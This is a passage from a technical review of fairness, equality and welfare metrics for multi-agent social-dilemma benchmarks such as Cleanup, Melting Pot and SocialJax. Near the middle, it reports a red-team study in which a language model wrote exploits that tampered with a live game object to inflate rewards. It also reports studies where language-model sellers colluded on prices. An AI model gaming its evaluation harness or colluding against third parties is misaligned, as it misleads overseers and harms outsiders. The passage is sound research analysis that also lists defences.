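The Gini coefficient assumes that nobody has less than nothing. Fines of 50 points easily break this assumption, and so does a charge for cleaning like the one in Gallego's version of Cleanup. Take two agents with returns of 30 and −20. The gap of 50 counts twice, the total is 10, and equality is 1 − 100/40 = −1.5. Small changes in the total then produce huge changes in the score:

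| Returns | Total | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 30 and −20 | 10 | −1.5 |
| 30 and −29 | 1 | −28.5 |
| 30 and −30 | 0 | undefined |
| 30 and −31 | −1 | 31.5 |
| −10 and −30 | −40 | 1.25 |
| −1 and −39 | −40 | 1.475 |

When the total is negative, the metric gives higher scores to less equal divisions. The last two groups lose the same amount, but the one that divides the loss less equally scores higher.

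These cases occur in practice. The first programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for Gallego's Cleanup, before any feedback, had an average equality of −3.06, with results from −15.9 to 1.00. A value as low as this requires a total that is positive but small compared with the gaps between the agents, and one such result can dominate an average. The paper that uses the N − 1 version states that the metric runs from 0 to 1, but it also reports that all its agents had negative returns early in training, when random policies often fired the punishment beam.

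If the equality score is negative, at least one agent must have had a negative return, because equality cannot fall below 1/N when all returns are zero or more. How far the score falls below zero means little, so it is safer to report the individual returns for such groups.

An equality score near 1 also calls for caution, because all the agents may be doing equally badly. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a group of ten agents that all cleaned and never ate. Its equality was 1.00 and its efficiency was −2.87, so each agent lost about 287 points per episode.

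A total of zero needs a separate rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) adds a small constant ε to the average in the denominator. If all agents have nothing, the gaps between them are also zero, so the Gini coefficient is 0 and the group counts as perfectly equal. This convention is defensible for resources that cannot fall below zero, but it does not help when gains and losses cancel. With returns of 30 and −30 and an ε of 0.001, equality would be −14,999.

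### What an average time leaves out

Sustainability depends only on when positive rewards arrive, not on how large they are. An agent that earns 1 point at step 10 and 100 points at step 90 has an average time of 50, even though it earned almost all of its reward at step 90. The calculation excludes fines and other losses.

The metric also gives every agent the same weight, however little it earns. Suppose the leading agent in group C picks its 85 apples in the first 85 steps, and the other three pick their 5 apples each in the last five steps of the episode. The leader's average time is 43 and the others' is 98, so sustainability is (43 + 3 × 98)/4 = 84. The average apple, however, is picked at step 51. The score is much later because the three agents that picked only 15 percent of the apples carry three quarters of the weight.

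An agent that never earns a reward has no average reward time. In Cleanup, this can easily happen to an agent that cleans for the whole episode. If the other three agents each have an average of 50, the group's sustainability score is 50 when the researcher leaves the fourth out, 37.5 when its time counts as 0, and 62.5 when it counts as 100. The formula doesn't specify which to use, and software may apply a default value without warning.

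Demir and colleagues describe sustainability as a measure of how evenly rewards are distributed over time, but their formula is the same average, which does not measure evenness. Group A's steady picking and a single burst at step 50 both score 50, while group D, whose harvest takes place within a quarter of the episode, scores highest. Later rewards raise the score, whether or not the delay protects anything. In Cleanup, where no apples grow until someone clears the river, a group that takes 500 of 1,000 steps to clear it and then eats steadily scores about 750, while a group that clears it in 50 steps scores about 525.

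A steady harvest over the whole episode scores (T + 1)/2, or about 500 in an episode of 1,000 steps. This is a better reference point than the maximum, and dividing scores by T makes episodes of different lengths comparable. The metric adds little in Gallego's Gathering, where agents cannot exhaust the apples. A simple Q-learner scored 508 there and Gemini's best programs scored 503, both close to the steady-harvest score, although the programs gathered six times as much. In Cleanup, agents that walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned scored 16, a collapse like group B's.

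### Over what period?

Suppose two agents alternate between episodes, with one taking all 100 apples each time. Equality is 0.5 in every episode, so its average is also 0.5. But if the researcher first adds up each agent's returns over two episodes, both agents have 100 and equality is 1. If the returns are summed over an odd number of episodes K, one agent has 100 more apples than the other and equality is 1 − 1/(2K), which is 0.83 for three episodes and 0.995 for 101.

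If the same agent wins every time, both calculations give 0.5, so comparing them shows whether agents take turns winning or one agent always wins. The equality formula is the only one of the four given by Perolat and colleagues that lacks the expectation sign, so it does not specify how to combine episodes. A paper therefore has to state the period over which it calculates equality.

When no return is negative, summing each agent's returns across episodes before calculating equality gives a score at least as high as averaging the episodes' equality scores, weighted by the group's total return in each. This is because the gap between two agents' summed returns cannot be larger than the sum of their gaps in the single episodes, and it is smaller whenever one agent earns more in some episodes and the other earns more in others.

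The right period for measuring equality may also be shorter than an episode. Some programs in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* rotate cleaning duty by the clock, and the Gemini programs built to help the worst-off agent reached an equality of 0.98 over 1,000 steps. During a single shift, the cleaners lose points while the others eat, so equality measured over that shift would be much lower. Whether that matters depends on whether an agent can wait for its turn.

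Over short periods, luck also lowers measured equality. If each of 10 apples is equally likely to go to either of two agents, their equality in a single episode averages only 0.88, compared with 0.99 for 1,000 apples. A group that gathers little will therefore tend to look less equal than a group that gathers a lot, even when no agent in either group has an advantage.

Sustainability has a similar ambiguity. Suppose an agent picks one apple at step 10 in one episode and nine apples around step 90 in the next. Its average collection time is 50 if each episode counts equally and 82 if each apple does.

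### From episodes to an estimate

One episode reveals little about a learning method, because chance affects the episode and also affects what the agents learned beforehand. Du and colleagues point to large differences between published results for the same algorithm on the same task, and call for standard ways of reporting uncertainty. For the four metrics, a sound procedure is:

1. Fix the group size, the episode length, the scaling of efficiency, the rule for agents that earn nothing and the period for equality.
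2. Train the whole group from scratch K times, each time with a new random seed.
3. Freeze the policies from each training run and let the group play M new episodes. State whether the agents still take random exploratory actions.
4. Compute each metric for every episode, or for every longer period, and average within the training run. Each run now supplies one number per metric.
5. Average the K numbers and calculate their standard deviation s.
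6. Report the average with a 95 percent interval of ± c × s/√K, where c comes from Student's t distribution and is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

The order of averaging in step 4 matters most for equality. Suppose agent 1 takes the entire return of 100 in one training run and agent 2 does so in another. Averaging returns by agent number across the runs gives both agents 50 and an equality of 1, even though one agent took everything in each run. The agents did not take turns, because the "agent 1" of one run and the "agent 1" of the next are separate learners that never interacted. Gallego averages each agent's returns over several test episodes before combining them, but in that case one program controls all the agents and uses their numbers to assign roles, so the numbers keep the same meaning across episodes.

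Step 6 divides by the square root of the number of training runs, not of episodes. The variance of the final average is approximately

(variance between runs)/K + (variance between episodes of one run)/(K × M).

Running more episodes reduces only the error from variation within runs. Suppose five runs have efficiencies of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.1. Their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval is 0.9 ± 0.36. If each efficiency is an average over 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 0.1 within the run, treating all 500 episodes as independent would give 0.9 ± 0.02. That interval is far too narrow, because the 100 episodes from the fourth run all share whatever went wrong in its training.

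Papers report the variation between runs in different ways. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which uses the same equality formula for societies of language models, gives 95 percent intervals over five simulation seeds. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego gives the lowest and highest results from three runs with five test seeds each. The study with the N − 1 formula gives standard deviations over ten training runs. A standard deviation describes how much the runs differ and does not shrink as runs are added, whereas an interval for the average narrows.

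The difference can change a conclusion. In a harder version of Cleanup, that study reports an efficiency of 0.31 for its new agents, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 0.14 for inequity-averse agents, with a standard deviation of 0.60. Over ten runs, the interval for the inequity-averse agents is 0.14 ± 0.43, which includes 0.31. The results support the claim that the new agents are more consistent, but the averages alone don't show that they earn more. An interval based on so few runs is also reliable only if the results cluster around their average. When they don't, a plot with one point per training run is more informative.

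## What do these metrics miss, and what are the alternatives?

The equality score compares agents' raw returns, so a group gets a perfect score only when every agent has the same return. This is a reasonable test of fairness if the agents have the same opportunities, but if their opportunities differ, equal returns may require one agent to exploit another.

### Fairness between unequal players

Demir and colleagues' two suspects both face a prisoner's dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction that adds five years to every sentence.

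| Outcome | Sentences (years) | Gap | Rescaled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 and 6 | 5 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Only the first confesses | 0 and 8 | 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Only the second confesses | 3 and 5 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| Both confess | 2 and 7 | 5 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

The suspects' prison sentences are closest in length when the second suspect betrays the first, so judging outcomes by the gap would favor this betrayal over mutual silence, the cooperative outcome. Penalizing inequality in an agent's reward creates the same problem. Suppose the second suspect loses α in reward for each year its sentence is longer than the first's, as in the envy term that Hughes and colleagues used. If the first suspect stays silent, the second saves a year by confessing and also narrows the gap from five years to two. The envy term therefore makes defection more attractive, raising the gain from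 1 to 1 + 3α.

Demir and colleagues therefore place each agent's result within that agent's own range before comparing agents:

rescaled result = (result − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible).

With sentences as negative numbers, one year for the first suspect becomes (−1 + 3)/(0 + 3) = 0.67, and six years for the second becomes (−6 + 8)/(−5 + 8) = 0.67. Mutual silence now counts as equal, and a one-sided confession is as unequal as possible. If guilt subtracts β from an agent's payoff for each unit of rescaled lead, betraying a silent partner saves one year but subtracts β. With β above 1, each suspect prefers silence as long as the other stays silent. The fear motive remains, because staying silent while the other confesses still adds a year to the sentence, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt.

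In a grid world, agents don't know their best and worst possible results, so Demir and colleagues instead use the highest and lowest values that an agent's running total of rewards has reached so far. They also let agents with more influence on the environment have stronger social preferences. Each agent directly sees only how its visible neighbours are doing and learns about the others through them.

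They tested these changes on inequity-averse agents and on agents with "social value orientation", which lose reward when the ratio of the others' average reward to their own departs from a target. In the version of Coins with unequal rewards, selfish learners took every coin they could and averaged zero reward. Inequity aversion based on raw rewards helped somewhat, though less for the high-reward agent. With the changes, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

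In Harvest, where half the agents earned three times as much per apple as the rest, raw comparisons did more harm. The low-reward agents fell behind, and inequity aversion penalised them so heavily that they stopped moving. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples and had a high sustainability score. Under social value orientation, both types fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time in time-out. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents to narrow the reward gap. Separate peace scores for each type revealed the difference in time-out, which a single score for the whole group would have missed. The modified agents showed no such difference.

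These comparisons introduce rescaling and local information together, so they don't isolate the effect of rescaling. But giving agents less information is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Rescaling also involves a judgement about which inequalities matter. It ignores the second suspect's five extra years, which is appropriate only if those years are not unfair. Years in prison are already a common unit, and rescaling discards the fact that one suspect serves six times as long as the other. The scores also depend on the ends of each range. If the first suspect faced ten years for staying silent alone, its one-year sentence under mutual silence would score 0.9 instead of 0.67. Mutual silence would then look unequal, although neither suspect's sentence for it had changed. When the range comes from experience, an agent that others have always kept away from the apples can reach the top of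 its range with very few apples.

### Equal rewards, unequal work

Suppose two agents in Cleanup eat 100 apples each, but one cleans the river 50 times and the other never does. If cleaning carries no penalty, equality is 1 despite the free riding. If each use of the cleaning beam subtracts a point, as in Gallego's version, their returns are 50 and 100, and equality falls to 0.83.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* measures labour directly by counting how often each agent uses the cleaning beam, then applies its equality formula to these counts instead of the returns. The score in this example is 0 however much cleaning reduces an agent's return. The study trained pairs of agents ten times each in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time.

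| Agents | Equality of reward | Equality of labour | Cleaning actions per step | Reward per cleaning action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the pair's average reward | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| Altruistic and fairness-seeking | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 1.03 |

The inequity-averse agents divided rewards much more evenly than work. In seven of their ten pairs, one agent cleaned at least 50 times per episode and the other did not. The free rider reduced inequality mostly by leaving some apples for the cleaner, not by cleaning more. The agents trained on average reward cleaned almost as much in total as the altruistic and fairness-seeking ones, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples.

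As agents gave less weight to their own rewards, they cleaned more and shared the work more evenly, but when they became almost selfless, equality of both reward and labour dropped sharply.

Equality of labour counts firing the cleaning beam at clean water as work. The researcher must also decide which actions are labour, which is easy in Cleanup but hard in Harvest, where an agent contributes by leaving apples alone. Equal work is also not always fair. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with greater influence should contribute more, but a perfect labour score requires all agents to contribute equally.

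### Four welfare functions

A group can share work and rewards evenly and still earn very little. Deciding whether greater equality is worth a lower total requires a welfare function. Four common ones are:

- The total adds up all returns.
- The worst-off return counts only the lowest one and is often called maximin or Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls.
- Nash welfare multiplies the returns.
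- A generalised Gini function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives lower ones at least as much weight as higher ones. The weights here are 3, 2 and 1.

Suppose three agents could reach any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Returns | Total | Worst-off | Product | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 24, 5, 1 | 30 | 1 | 120 | 37 |
| X | 14, 10, 2 | 26 | 2 | 280 | 40 |
| Y | 10, 8, 4 | 22 | 4 | 320 | 38 |
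| Z | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 | 36 |

Each function ranks a different outcome highest. The total return is highest in W, because a point adds the same amount to it whoever receives the point. The return of the worst-off agent is highest in Z. If outcomes are ranked by that return, no gain to the others can justify even a small loss to the worst-off agent.

The product is highest in Y. It depends on proportional changes, so doubling one agent's return makes up for halving another's. If any agent's return is zero, the product is zero, however well the others do. Negative returns make the product meaningless, since two negative returns multiply to a positive number.

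The generalised Gini function ranks X highest. It counts one point for the poorest agent as much as three for the richest, however large the gap between them. It would rank outcomes by their total if the weights were equal, and it would be the worst-off rule if all the weight were on the lowest return. Multiplying the average return by the equality score also gives a generalised Gini function, with weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three agents. X, Y and Z all score 6 on that measure, so combining the two metrics this way involves a value judgement.

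All these rules assume that the agents' rewards are on scales that researchers can compare. The way an agent learns gives little reason to believe this. Multiplying all its rewards by 10 doesn't change which policies are best for it, and neither does adding the same bonus to every episode. But either change can reverse a welfare ranking. If only the third agent's returns change, the preferred outcomes are:

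| Welfare function | Original returns | Third agent's returns × 10 | Third agent's returns + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | W | Z | W |
| Worst-off | Z | X | X |
| Product | Y | Y | X |
| Generalised Gini | X | Z | X |

Changing the scale of an agent's returns doesn't affect how the product ranks outcomes, but moving their zero point can. The total is sensitive to scale instead. Rescaling each agent's returns to its own range removes both problems, but the ranking then depends on the best and worst results assigned to each agent. When every reward is an apple, researchers can compare agents by counting apples. If one agent gets 1.5 points per apple and another gets 0.5, researchers have to decide whether an apple really is worth three times as much to the first agent.

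### One declared function or several metrics?

A researcher who chooses a welfare function after seeing the results could make any of the four outcomes look best. Declaring one function before training prevents this and lets readers criticise the value judgement. It also decides trade-offs that a list of metrics leaves unresolved, such as whether Z's perfect equality makes up for its low total.

The case for several metrics is that readers may reasonably reject the declared function, and that a function of returns alone cannot show when agents harvested, who did the work or how many were in time-out. Separate measures also help explain why a group did badly, such as whether it cleaned too much or too little in Gallego's example.

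The two approaches are compatible, since a paper can declare one function for ranking methods and also publish every agent's return so that readers can apply another. The choice of function hardly matters if one method leads under all plausible functions, but if the ranking changes, the conclusion depends on a value judgement that more training runs cannot settle.

### Who is counted?

All these measures count only the players. Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost them $2 a unit, and each seller charges either $4 or $6. Buyers purchase 10 units minus one for every dollar of the lower price, so they buy six units at $4 and four at $6. The cheaper seller gets every sale, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the sales evenly.

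If both sellers charge $6, each earns $8. If both charge $4, each earns $6. A seller that undercuts a rival charging $6 earns $12, and the rival earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means keeping prices high.

| Both charge | Sellers' total profit | Sellers' equality | Buyers' surplus | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $12 | 1 | $18 | $30 |
| $6 | $16 | 1 | $8 | $24 |

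Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Cooperation raises the sellers' total by $4 and costs buyers $10. The other $6 is lost because some worthwhile sales no longer happen. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) explains that colluding firms in general supply less, so they reduce overall efficiency as well as taking money from buyers.

Learning algorithms can reach such outcomes without being told to collude. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which Q-learning sellers repeatedly set prices. The sellers could not communicate and started with no knowledge of the market. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both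 then gradually returned to high prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers but remained substantial with three or four.

The punishments matter because high prices alone don't prove that sellers have learned to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Q-learners without memory held back output even more than those with memory. Sellers that can't remember a price cut can't punish it, so those high prices may have come from a failure to learn. The distinction makes little difference to buyers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that the prices themselves harm consumers, not the policies or learning algorithms behind them.

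Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to finish learning, a delay that language models avoid. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told language model sellers to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting that they cooperate or avoid price wars. Pairs quickly reached prices above the competitive level. When the prompt repeated that long-term profit was important, profits came close to those of a monopolist. When it mentioned that lower prices could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

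Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. They paused a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. Their main results also held with a newer model, GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language model agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and they divided the markets among themselves.

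It is less clear how often this happens outside simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes studies in which collusion disappeared when Q-learners explored enough, or broke down when sellers moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that in some simulated markets, algorithms that chose both prices and advertising set prices below the fully competitive level, which left consumers better off. By contrast, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a field study in which pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one gas station. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since helping each station set better prices should also have raised margins where a station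 had no competitor. The law offers buyers limited protection, because coordination without communication is generally lawful.

Harvest and Cleanup include no one outside the group of agents, such as buyers in a market. A method that helps agents cooperate in these games could also help sellers keep prices high, and its benchmark score would not reflect the harm to buyers. To measure such harm, researchers have to model the people affected and include their gains and losses in the welfare function.

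### When metrics become targets

Metrics can also change behaviour when developers use them to improve agents. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego showed language models the social metrics but still told them to maximise average reward. As well as increasing efficiency, as already described, this feedback raised the equality of Gemini's Cleanup programs from 0.13 to 0.54 and their sustainability from 386 to 433. Equality for Claude Sonnet's programs rose from −0.47 to 0.09. The models used the metrics as clues to what was going wrong, so this experiment doesn't show what happens when a model tries to maximise them.

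*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* uses a metric as the optimization target. Gallego had one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, improve the process by which another model wrote programs for the agents. Claude could change the other model's instructions, feedback, helper functions and number of revisions, and it kept a change only if the target score rose on separate test episodes. The target was the group's total reward per step in four of the eight Cleanup runs and the lowest return of any agent in the other four.

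| Model writing the programs | Target | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, targeting the worst-off agent's return instead of the total lowered efficiency by about 1 percent and raised that agent's return by 501 points. With Sonnet, it lowered efficiency by about 18 percent. Each row averages only two runs, but the programs' designs support the explanation. When the target was the total, the researcher encouraged fixed roles, so the same agents kept giving up reward to clean. When the target was the worst-off agent's return, it added a fairness mechanism in all four runs. In three, agents took turns cleaning, and in the fourth, all agents switched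 between cleaning and eating at the same time. The researcher's instructions mentioned neither mechanism.

Targeting fairness can even raise efficiency. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, efficiency was 1.71 when the researcher targeted the worst-off agent's return and 0.87 when it targeted efficiency. Gallego suggests that the structure needed for fairness also helped the weaker model coordinate, but each target was run only once. In Gathering, where nobody has to give up reward to work for the group, targeting efficiency alone produced an equality of 0.96 to 0.98.

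These programs don't show that self-interested agents would share the work. A single program controlled all ten agents, so none could refuse its turn to clean. Gallego therefore treats the results as solutions to a coordination problem, not as equilibria.

The researcher could not edit the evaluation code, which removed the most direct way to cheat. The researcher could still have cheated in other ways, for example by writing helper functions with fixed moves or tailoring settings to the test episodes. Gallego inspected the final version from each of the 12 runs, including four in Gathering, and found no such exploits.

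In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego found no cheating in the main experiments either, but then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and the model wrote five attacks. The programs received the live game as an object in memory, and the safety check could not distinguish reading the game's contents from changing them. One agent ran each attack in Cleanup while the other nine walked to the nearest apple.

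| Attack | Attacker's return |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Teleport onto apples | 34 |
| Disable rivals | 103 |
| Remove all waste | 765 |
| Create apples at every step | 999 |
| Combination of attacks | 1,000 |

Creating apples also benefited the other agents. The group's efficiency rose to 5.99, higher than any legitimate program achieved, and its sustainability was 500.5, exactly the score for a steady harvest over 1,000 steps. A count of the apples left at the end, the kind of measure SocialJax uses, would probably have looked good too. The attack did not show up in the social metrics because the group did receive the rewards, even though the agents had not solved the dilemma. Detecting it requires checks on the game itself. Gallego lists three standard defences: giving programs read-only access, checking the game's state for unauthorised changes, and running the programs in a separate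 process.

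## How do benchmark suites score agents in social dilemmas?

Most of the studies described so far used their own versions of Harvest or Cleanup, with different rules for apples, fines and waste, so readers cannot compare their scores directly. A benchmark suite fixes a set of games and a scoring method, so any team can run its agents on the same test. Melting Pot, first released in 2021, tests how agents behave with others they did not train with. SocialJax runs similar games much faster.

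### A familiar game with unfamiliar players

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) objected in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that existing suites for multi-agent learning did not aim to measure how agents cope with new situations. Developers test image classifiers on pictures held back from training. Testing agents in new environments takes much more work, because building each environment is like designing a computer game. Leibo and colleagues avoided most of this work by reusing the same game with different co-players, who are part of an agent's environment.

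Leibo and colleagues call the game, with its map, objects and rules, a substrate. The agents under test are the focal population, and they may train in the substrate without limit. The background population consists of agents that Leibo and colleagues trained separately and that the focal agents never meet in training. A test scenario combines a substrate with a background population, and the focal agents cannot learn during it. The first version of the suite had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios, for two to sixteen players.

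The number of strangers varies by scenario. Focal agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios. Leibo and colleagues explain why both are needed using the example of a self-driving car maker, who can't know in advance whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. A "universalization" scenario has no strangers, and copies of a single focal agent fill every place.

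The main score is the focal agents' average return. With m focal players, it is

score = (1/m) × Σ R_i, summed over the focal players only.

One scenario in Clean Up, a game for seven, has three background agents that eat apples and never clean the river. The test runs as follows:

1. Seven agents train together in Clean Up for a billion steps.
2. For each test episode, the evaluator draws four focal players from the seven trained agents. Each draw is independent, so the same agent can fill two places.
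3. The three free riders take the other places.
4. The group plays an episode of 1,000 steps.
5. The evaluator averages the returns of the four focal players and ignores those of the free riders.

Step 2 makes a fixed division of labour risky. Suppose two of the seven trained agents always clean and the other five always eat. In four independent draws, the probability of getting no cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or 26 percent, and the probability of getting exactly one is 42 percent. A single agent cannot keep the river clean enough for apples to grow quickly, so about two thirds of test groups would have too few cleaners.

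### What the training scores concealed

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in an ordinary version and a version trained on a common reward. The table gives the average returns for one of them, V-MPO.

| Game and co-players | Trained on own reward | Trained on common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, training partners | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up, three free riders | 0.0 | 28.4 |
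| Clean Up, four agents that mostly clean | 280.5 | 354.5 |
| Clean Up, seven copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, two greedy strangers | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest: Open, six greedy strangers | 15.9 | 13.4 |

In Clean Up, the common-reward agents appeared successful in training but lost 85 percent of their return among free riders. The apples the free riders ate probably don't explain the whole loss. If the orchard had stayed as productive as in training and each free rider had eaten twice as much as each focal agent, the focal agents would still have averaged 132. The result for seven copies of one agent suggests that the group had relied on some agents to clean and others to eat, since seven cleaners would eat little and seven eaters would soon run out of apples.

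A low training score can also be misleading. In Clean Up, the ordinary agents earned nothing when they played with one another because none of them cleaned, but they could pick apples well enough once others did the cleaning.

In Commons Harvest: Open, the common-reward agents scored four times as much as the ordinary ones in training, but slightly less among six unfamiliar, greedy players. Leibo and colleagues attribute such reversals to the partners that common-reward agents train with, since an agent that has only met cooperators has no reason to learn how to deal with a defector. The clearest case is a stag hunt, where another algorithm, OPRE, averaged 41.6 in training with a common reward and 29.5 without it. The common-reward agents scored 2.4 and the ordinary ones 26.4 when placed alone among players who nearly always defected.

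Across the whole suite, the common-reward agents did worse than the ordinary ones. But in Clean Up, only common-reward agents learned to do much better than chance with their training partners. Leibo and colleagues conclude that agents will need to adjust how selfish they are depending on which agents they are with.

### What return per head leaves out

Melting Pot scores measure how well agents adapt to strangers. In some scenarios that means taking advantage of them, so a high score is not always a sign of cooperation. When four background agents do the cleaning, a focal agent scores highest by eating. In a prisoner's dilemma scenario, one focal agent joins seven unconditional cooperators, and the stated objective is to exploit them. Ordinary agents trained with the A3C algorithm earned 30.9 there, while those trained on a common reward earned 5.7.

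Because the score is an average, it also doesn't show how the focal agents divide their returns. Leibo and colleagues proposed two secondary metrics, the background players' average return and the equality of their returns, to show whether newcomers harm the population they join. Neither measures inequality among the focal agents. The equality metric replaces negative returns with zero, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but leaves out losses. Leibo and colleagues also state that this metric is 0 when only one of the m background players has a positive return, but their formula gives 1/m.

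Published scores also need care because Leibo and colleagues rescaled each scenario so that the worst agent they tested scored 0 and the best scored 1. In Clean Up with three free riders, the common-reward V-MPO agents score 1 with a return of 28.4 only because every other agent did worse.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) revised and enlarged the suite, and a clear majority of its scenarios have mixed incentives. However, some results on Melting Pot games don't come from those scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, reports training and testing agents on four of the games without unfamiliar partners and with the individual rewards replaced by their sum. Its results are therefore evidence about teamwork, not about how agents handle strangers or conflicting interests.

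### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 used Melting Pot to compare agents from different teams. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers tested 23 teams' final entries on 51 scenarios they had held back. The organisers reported that the winning entry used a hard-coded policy, with rules its developers had written for particular games ("substrates") they knew. The contest allowed this, but the result provides little evidence about whether a learning method can produce cooperative agents.

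Tešić and colleagues then asked whether the other leading entries had won by cooperating. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention, and Tešić and colleagues used seven of these labels. For each entry, they estimated a chance θ_j of coping when ability j is required, and a base chance ρ that applies wherever an ability is not required. The expected score in a scenario is the product of seven numbers, θ_j for each required ability and ρ for each of the others.

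Suppose entry A has a ρ of 0.95 and a θ of 0.6 for reciprocity, while entry B has 0.90 for both.

| Scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| No social demand | 0.95⁷ = 0.70 | 0.90⁷ = 0.48 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.95⁶ × 0.6 = 0.44 | 0.90⁷ = 0.48 |

B is better in scenarios that require reciprocity, but A has the higher average even if half the scenarios do. The contest results resembled this example. Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, and some lower-scoring ones had higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their lead in scenarios where cooperation brought no advantage.

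The evidence for this is suggestive. Some demands occur in only a few scenarios, and the model does not account for differences between substrates, so an entry that plays one game badly can seem to lack whatever ability that game's scenarios require. Tešić and colleagues also kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, and compared only the entries whose scores their model predicted reasonably well.

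A later contest applied the same idea to language model agents. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), few did well across environments that differed in structure and social setting.

### Nine games on a graphics processor

Training agents in Melting Pot is slow. SocialJax rebuilds this kind of game in JAX, a library for numerical work on graphics processors, and most of its nine environments come from Melting Pot 2.0. It speeds up training by running many copies of a game in parallel. Together, 4,096 copies of Clean Up run at about 610,000 steps per second. A single copy runs at about 1,100 steps per second, which is slower than the original's 2,700.

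A billion training steps in Coins take under three hours, according to *SocialJax*, compared with about 150 or 1,300 hours for two public training programs on Melting Pot. The researchers extrapolated the longer times from measured speeds rather than running the full training. The comparison is also imperfect because SocialJax agents receive a grid of object codes, while Melting Pot agents receive images. Even so, the speedup matters for a small laboratory, which could do ten training runs of Coins in about 30 hours instead of the 1,500 needed with the faster Melting Pot program.

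For each environment, the researchers report returns, a Schelling diagram and a count of one behaviour.

| Environment | How an agent can help the group | Behaviour count |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Leave the other player's coins | Coins collected in the agent's own colour |
| Commons Harvest: Open, Closed and Partnership | Leave enough apples for regrowth | Apples remaining on the map |
| Clean Up | Clear the river | Water tiles cleaned |
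| Coop Mining | Mine gold with others instead of iron alone | Gold mined |
| Mushrooms | Eat blue mushrooms, which reward only the others | Blue mushrooms eaten |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triple in number | Tokens received |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Gather "cooperate" items before meeting a rival | "Cooperate" items gathered |

The three Harvest games differ in their walls. In Closed, one agent can guard the entrance to a room of apples. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.

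The Schelling diagrams do not always match the researchers' own labels. The researchers class Coop Mining as a stag hunt, which has fear but no greed, yet its diagram mainly shows greed. They class Mushrooms as chicken, which has greed but no fear, yet its diagram shows fear. The cooperators in these diagrams were trained on a common reward and the defectors on their individual rewards, so the curves reflect what those agents learned as well as the rules of the game.

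### How much reward should agents share?

The *SocialJax* researchers also varied how far agents care about one another's rewards, using Willis and colleagues' method of reward sharing. They describe each setting by a ratio q, the weight an agent gives to another agent's reward relative to its own. With n agents, the share of its own reward that each agent keeps is

s = 1/(1 + q(n − 1)).

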